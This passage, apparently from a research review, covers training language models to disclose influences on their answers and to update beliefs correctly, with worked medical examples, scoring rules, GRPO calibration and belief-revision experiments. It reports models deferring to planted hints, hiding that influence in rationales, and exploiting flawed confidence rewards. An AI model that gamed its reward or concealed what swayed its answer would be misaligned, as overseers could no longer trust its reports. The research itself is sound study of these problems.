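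Hase and Potts point out that these hints all rely on negation, which language models handled badly in earlier research. They also tried hints without negation, such as an endorsement from a bully, but these did not strongly dissuade the models. Negation can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B understood the hints well enough to change its answers, and with only two options, "not A" conveys the same information as "B". The simulator predicted correctly from the rewritten rationales used in training, so it doesn't seem to be the problem either, and the cause remains unclear.

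The experiment is only a rough guide to contrary evidence in medicine, because a blood test result doesn't state a conclusion the way a comment marking an option as incorrect does. The result must be interpreted, and it may not indicate which other disease is present. But if training cannot make a model reliably disclose that a plain "not A" influenced its answer, there is little reason to expect it to do so for a test result that the model must interpret.

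### Honest rationales and sound judgement

Even if this training worked for every kind of evidence, a model could still explain evidence away. The table gives three hypothetical responses to the breathless patient, where researchers add the normal BNP result to the text or remove it. With the figures used earlier, that result makes lung disease the more likely diagnosis.

| Rationale | Verdict with the BNP result | Verdict without it | Does the rationale predict the second verdict? | Does the verdict give the result its proper weight? |
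|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Typical heart failure. Normal BNP is probably a laboratory error." | Heart failure | Heart failure | Yes | No |
| "Heavy smoking points to lung disease." | Lung disease | Heart failure | No | Yes |
| "I would have said heart failure, but the normal BNP makes lung disease more likely." | Lung disease | Heart failure | Yes | Yes |

Counterfactual simulation training would reward the first rationale because a simulator could correctly infer from it that the BNP made no difference. It would rewrite the second rationale, even though its verdict is better. The method rewards a rationale for showing whether the evidence changed the answer, regardless of whether the evidence should have changed it.

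Hase and Potts take no position on what counts as good evidence, and they say a trained model may still defer to hints. One physics question included a false note that the correct answer was that doubling the Sun's mass would make its pull on Mars four times as strong. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply asserted that answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would only double and wrote that the note "seems wrong physically", but still gave the note's answer. The largest weights go to cases in which the model followed a hint, so setting those weights above 5 can make it follow hints more often.

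*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar result with a different training method. Training did not make models more resistant to wrong hints on mathematics problems, but it did keep the hints' influence visible in the chain of thought.

Disclosure is still useful. Someone who reads that a model deferred to a neuroscientist on a point of law can disregard the deference and consider the legal argument. The first rationale in the table is less useful, because a reader would have to find out whether the laboratory had made an error.

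Researchers therefore need to test separately whether a model discloses what changed its answer and whether it weighs evidence well. To test how trained models weigh evidence, they could use the test that Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma, which varies the stated accuracy of the advice and uses Bayes' rule as the standard. Because the source would be reliable in some cases and not in others, a model that always followed it or always ignored it would fail, however candid its rationales.

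## Rewarding models for updating beliefs correctly

A model that discloses every influence on its answer can still give a blood test the wrong weight. To train a model to weigh evidence correctly, developers need a reward that depends on how much its belief changed. The usual reward for reasoning models is too coarse, because it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With the figures used earlier, a normal BNP lowers the breathless patient's probability of heart failure from 0.8 to 0.29. Over many such patients, a model would get more reward by diagnosing lung disease, so training would move it in the right direction. But a model whose probability fell to 0.45 and one whose probability fell to 0.01 would both choose lung disease and get the same reward. If the evidence should weaken a verdict without overturning it, such as by lowering a doctor's confidence from 99% to 91%,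 the reward doesn't teach the model to become less confident, because the best answer hasn't changed.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how this reward affects a model's confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points and did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap grew from 40 points before training to 46 after. When the reward also scored the stated confidence, the gap shrank to 3 points on the training task and 21 points on the other six sets. Accuracy on the training task changed little.

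### Why the true probability earns the best score

The addition was a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which people get their best expected score by stating their true probability. Damani and colleagues used the Brier score, the same squared error that He and colleagues used to grade forecasts. If an event has probability *p* and the model states *q*, then

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

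The first term does not depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For the breathless patient, a model that states 0.29 has an expected penalty of 0.21, and one that sticks to 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.47.

Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, then for an event with a probability of 0.29, the average penalty would be 0.41 for stating 0.29 but only 0.29 for stating 0, so training would teach false certainty.

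A model that chooses both its answer and its confidence can avoid any penalty under the Brier score alone by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. A sincere answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, has an expected penalty of 0.21. Adding one point for a correct answer fixes this. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected reward becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that this works only if the Brier penalty counts no more than the point for correctness. If it counted double, a sincere answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, which is worse than the absurd answer's zero. They found that models trained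 on ordinary question sets can learn to exploit rewards with this kind of flaw.

The training algorithm can also undermine a good scoring rule. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt the same question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this division makes models overconfident even under a proper scoring rule. Overconfident forecasts are penalized most when the unlikely outcome happens, and the division shrinks those penalties to ordinary size. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same problem in a model trained to forecast events. With the division, the model's probabilities got steadily worse, although it picked the most likely outcome about as often.

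### Training beliefs, decisions or both

A doctor has to make a decision as well as estimate a probability, and the right decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks in which they could calculate the correct probability. In the clinical task, the model reads a note about an artificial patient, estimates the probability of pneumonia or a cold, and decides whether to order further tests.

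Suppose the penalty is 2 for ordering unnecessary tests and 8 for missing an infection. The model should then order tests whenever the probability of infection is above 20%. If the correct probability is 30%, the expected penalty is 1.4 for ordering tests and 2.4 for not ordering them. A model that doesn't order them therefore has a regret of 1, the difference between its expected penalty and that of the best choice. If the model estimated the probability at 10%, its choice followed from its belief, and the whole regret is belief loss. If it estimated 30%, its belief was correct, but it failed to act on it.

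Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of training, each using GRPO:

- Belief-only training rewards 1 − (stated probability − correct probability)².
- Decision-only training rewards 1 − regret, with regret scaled so that the largest possible value is 1.
- Separate training uses half of the examples for each.
- Sequential training first rewards the stated probability. It then shows the model the costs and rewards the decision that the model's own stated probability implies.

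The belief reward has the same best answer as the Brier score, but it compares the model's probability with the correct one rather than with one patient's outcome, so luck doesn't affect the reward. The table shows the changes on the clinical task, in points on a scale where 100 is the largest possible regret. The last two columns start from different levels because the untrained model already made better decisions after stating a probability.

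| Training | Belief loss | Regret when asked only for a decision | Regret when asked after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs only | −7.9 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| Decisions only | −3.5 | −18.0 | −7.3 |
| Both, separately | −6.9 | −15.3 | −8.9 |
| Both, in sequence | −7.6 | −4.2 | −11.4 |

On a task about hail warnings, belief-only training cut belief loss by 12.5 points. Regret fell by only 2.4 points when the model went straight to a decision, but by 11.1 when it had just written down its probability. The improved beliefs seem to have helped decisions mainly when the probability was already in the text. Sequential training had the same weakness, and separate training gave the most consistent gains.

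Decision-only training may have taught the model to weigh the evidence without teaching it to report the result. The model had to decide under nine different pairs of costs, and to choose correctly under all nine, it must in effect know the probability to within about ten points. Sun and colleagues note in their appendix that the Brier score is proportional to the average cost of such decisions over every possible pair. They suggest, however, that decision-only training may teach a shortcut that bypasses beliefs. On the clinical task, the model's decisions agreed with its stated probabilities 18 points more often after this training, which counts against a shortcut, but on the hail task they agreed 12 points less often.

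Targets that include uncertainty also help in supervised training. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that models came close to Bayesian behaviour when fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian's outputs, but not when fine-tuned on the true answers.

### Rewarding an agent for waiting

An agent that gathers its own evidence must also decide when it has enough. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained three small vision-language models to make this decision, using a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs.

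In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of one half. The simulator knows the rules of the game and can calculate this posterior, the correct probability given the evidence so far, at every turn. A reward for the final answer would give a guess of "cup 4" either 1 or 0, depending on luck. Sin and colleagues instead reward each action according to

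reward = log P(action | teacher, posterior)

where the teacher is a program that looks ahead from the posterior and prefers actions likely to end in a correct answer. Lifting another cup earns about 0. Naming cup 4 earns about −7.4 even if the cylinder is there.

The table shows the share of attempts in which the agents answered with sufficient evidence. In the first two benchmarks, evidence is sufficient when the posterior of the leading answer is at least 95%. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so evidence there is sufficient when the agent has met every evidence requirement of the task.

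| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Correct after training, given sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames (new games of the kinds used in training) | 8% | 51% | 66% |
| Pro-Worlds (unfamiliar visual puzzles) | 0.4% | 12% | 74% |
| RoboQuest (unfamiliar tasks in simulated kitchens) | 36% | 74% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Two common methods that rewarded only the final answer lowered it by 1 and 5 points.

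Before each action, the agents also wrote down which answers they still thought possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the note listed several possibilities, untrained agents gave a final answer anyway 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%, although the reward did not depend on the note. In the one model tested, rewarding only the note left accuracy on HiddenGames unchanged and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that better beliefs need not produce better decisions.

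The training fixed premature closure, but it did not teach the agents to interpret evidence. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before, and their notes were not consistently more accurate. Because they now reached sufficient evidence more often, the share of attempts in which they had it and still answered wrongly rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. One trained model often checked its favoured answer before committing, for example by lifting the cup it had named. But when that answer was wrong, its next note named the same wrong answer 66% of the time. An agent can therefore run the right test and still keep a refuted verdict, as some of the research agents did.

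### Scientific evidence, its order and its combination

Scientists rarely know the correct posterior, but they learn how experiments turn out. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 training cases from published results on how drugs affect gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits. In each case, the model sees up to 16 related results and states a probability, and training scores that probability against the experiment's actual result. One case concerned whether the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of bowel cancer cells. The drug had raised the gene's activity in two other cell lines. A trained model gave a probability of 0.20 that the drug would lower activity in the bowel cancer cells, and the experiment showed that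 it raised activity there too.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked more likely hypotheses above less likely ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 75% and 74%. But their Brier scores were no better than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model: one that states a probability immediately, one that reasons first, and a classifier that outputs a number directly. All three scored better than 0.25 in every field, and the classifier did best, at 0.177.

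Part of this advantage came from learning the right scale for the probabilities. By design, half of the hypotheses were true, but the untrained models' probabilities implied that far fewer were. A simple correction fitted to known outcomes brought Opus 5's score to 0.200, close to the 0.192 that the trained model that answers immediately reached with the same correction. Training also improved how well that model ranked the hypotheses, which no such correction can do.

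Igoe and colleagues converted every change of belief into decibans to see whether the models gave each result its proper weight. The size of a change in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio it implies, so a result that multiplies the odds by 10 weighs 10 decibans. When answering immediately, the untrained Qwen3 changed its beliefs by about eight times as many decibans as the outcomes justified. After training, its updates were close to the right size. The classifier still overreacted by a factor of more than two, despite its better Brier score.

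Two further tests check whether the models combine evidence consistently. In the first, one strong result appears at different positions among nine neutral ones. The order effect is how much higher the model's final belief is when the strong result comes first. In the second, the model sees a supporting result, then an invented mirror image of it that opposes the hypothesis equally strongly, then both together. The combination error is the difference between the effect of the pair and the sum of the separate effects. The order effect and the combination error should both be zero.

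| Model | Order effect (decibans) | Combination error (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, immediate answer, untrained | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, immediate answer, trained | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning, untrained | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning, trained | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, trained as a classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |

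Training greatly reduced the combination error but did not remove it. An error of 7.54 decibans is a factor of 5.7 in the odds, and one of 0.94 is a factor of about 1.2. The order effects were all small, and even the largest would move a belief only from 50% to 56%. In the model that reasons first, training reversed the effect, so that a strong result counted for slightly less when it came first. The classifier had the best Brier score of the three versions but the worst results on both tests, so a good average score does not guarantee consistent updating.

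The combination test relies on adding the weights of two results, which is correct only if the results are independent given the truth of the hypothesis. If two otherwise identical experiments gave opposite results, a careful scientist might distrust both.

These rewards also don't depend on the rationale. The version of the model that answered immediately scored slightly better than the one that reasoned first, so a model can state well-calibrated probabilities without giving any reasons to check.

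### Reinforcement learning can strengthen a prior

All of this assumes that the model sometimes revises its beliefs during training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model rarely does this. They trained tiny language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what each model had learned to expect.

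In one game, a key normally opens a chest but jams 20% of the time. In a share *v* of games the lock has changed, the key never works, and another tool, such as a hammer, does. After *k* failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k)

If *v* is 5%, this probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one move left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is better once π exceeds 44%.

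The player in the training games switched tools with probability π(k), and the models learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for getting out of the room. The table shows how often they chose the hammer over the key.

| Situation | Probability that the lock has changed | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks change 5% of the time, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% |
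| Locks change 5% of the time, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| Locks change 30% of the time, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% |

The reward moved the models towards the better choice in each situation without making them more stubborn, and they achieved 74% to 95% of the available improvement. So a reward for success alone can teach a model when to abandon a familiar answer. But the models' choices no longer matched the probabilities, because the reward depended on good choices and not on accurate beliefs.

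Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made switching rare in the training games. When the player switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, the models learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When it switched in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, they learned to switch in none of 90 runs, and reinforcement learning cut the small probability that they had still given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. This happens because GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Meanwhile, using the key still wins ordinary games, so training keeps reinforcing it.

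The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win predicted whether a run would learn to switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning to switch, and with about 80 it had a 90% chance. Suppose a diagnostic model abandons a refuted diagnosis in 1 of 1,000 attempts and training makes a group of eight attempts at each case (invented figures). About 0.8% of groups would contain a revision, so reaching 35 would take roughly 4,400 cases in which revising was correct. A model that never revised would never reach 35, and whenever its first diagnosis happened to be right, the reward would strengthen its tendency to keep first diagnoses.

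Longer training can help. After training four to eight times as long, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before. Developers can also show the model successful revisions first, much as Jhaveri and colleagues had models imitate better test choices. They can also reward each step. In Sin and colleagues' experiments, 19% to 53% of groups gave no training signal by the end of training when only the final answer earned a reward, compared with about 2% to 14% when the posterior determined the reward.

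The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. The largest model had 85 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. The experiments tested only one kind of revision, in which the model switched tools after its own failures.

### Who supplies the correct belief

Sun's and Sin's rewards, like the comparison with an ideal player in the chest game, require knowing the correct posterior. A simulator can calculate it from its own rules. For a real patient with a normal BNP, a developer would need the probability of heart failure before the test, the probability of a normal result given each disease, and the laboratory's failure rate. Doctors may disagree about all of these.

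Even in an artificial task, the correct answer can be disputed. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, models estimated a probability from a table of past cases. The official answer assumed that only the number of features present mattered, but the prompt did not mention this assumption. When Sun and colleagues instead scored the models against the frequency among exactly matching cases, average regret on the hardest version fell by 25%, so some of what had looked like poor reasoning was a defensible alternative reading of the data.

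Igoe and colleagues don't need a posterior because they score probabilities against outcomes, but this requires many cases with trustworthy outcomes. They had 32,000 training cases in each field. A classifier trained on two fields and tested on the third retained only 26% to 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score. It stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. The calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses were true in every field.

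In medicine, the recorded outcome is often a doctor's final diagnosis. If the doctor explained away a normal BNP and nobody corrected the error, the recorded outcome is "heart failure", and a proper scoring rule would reward a model for predicting it.
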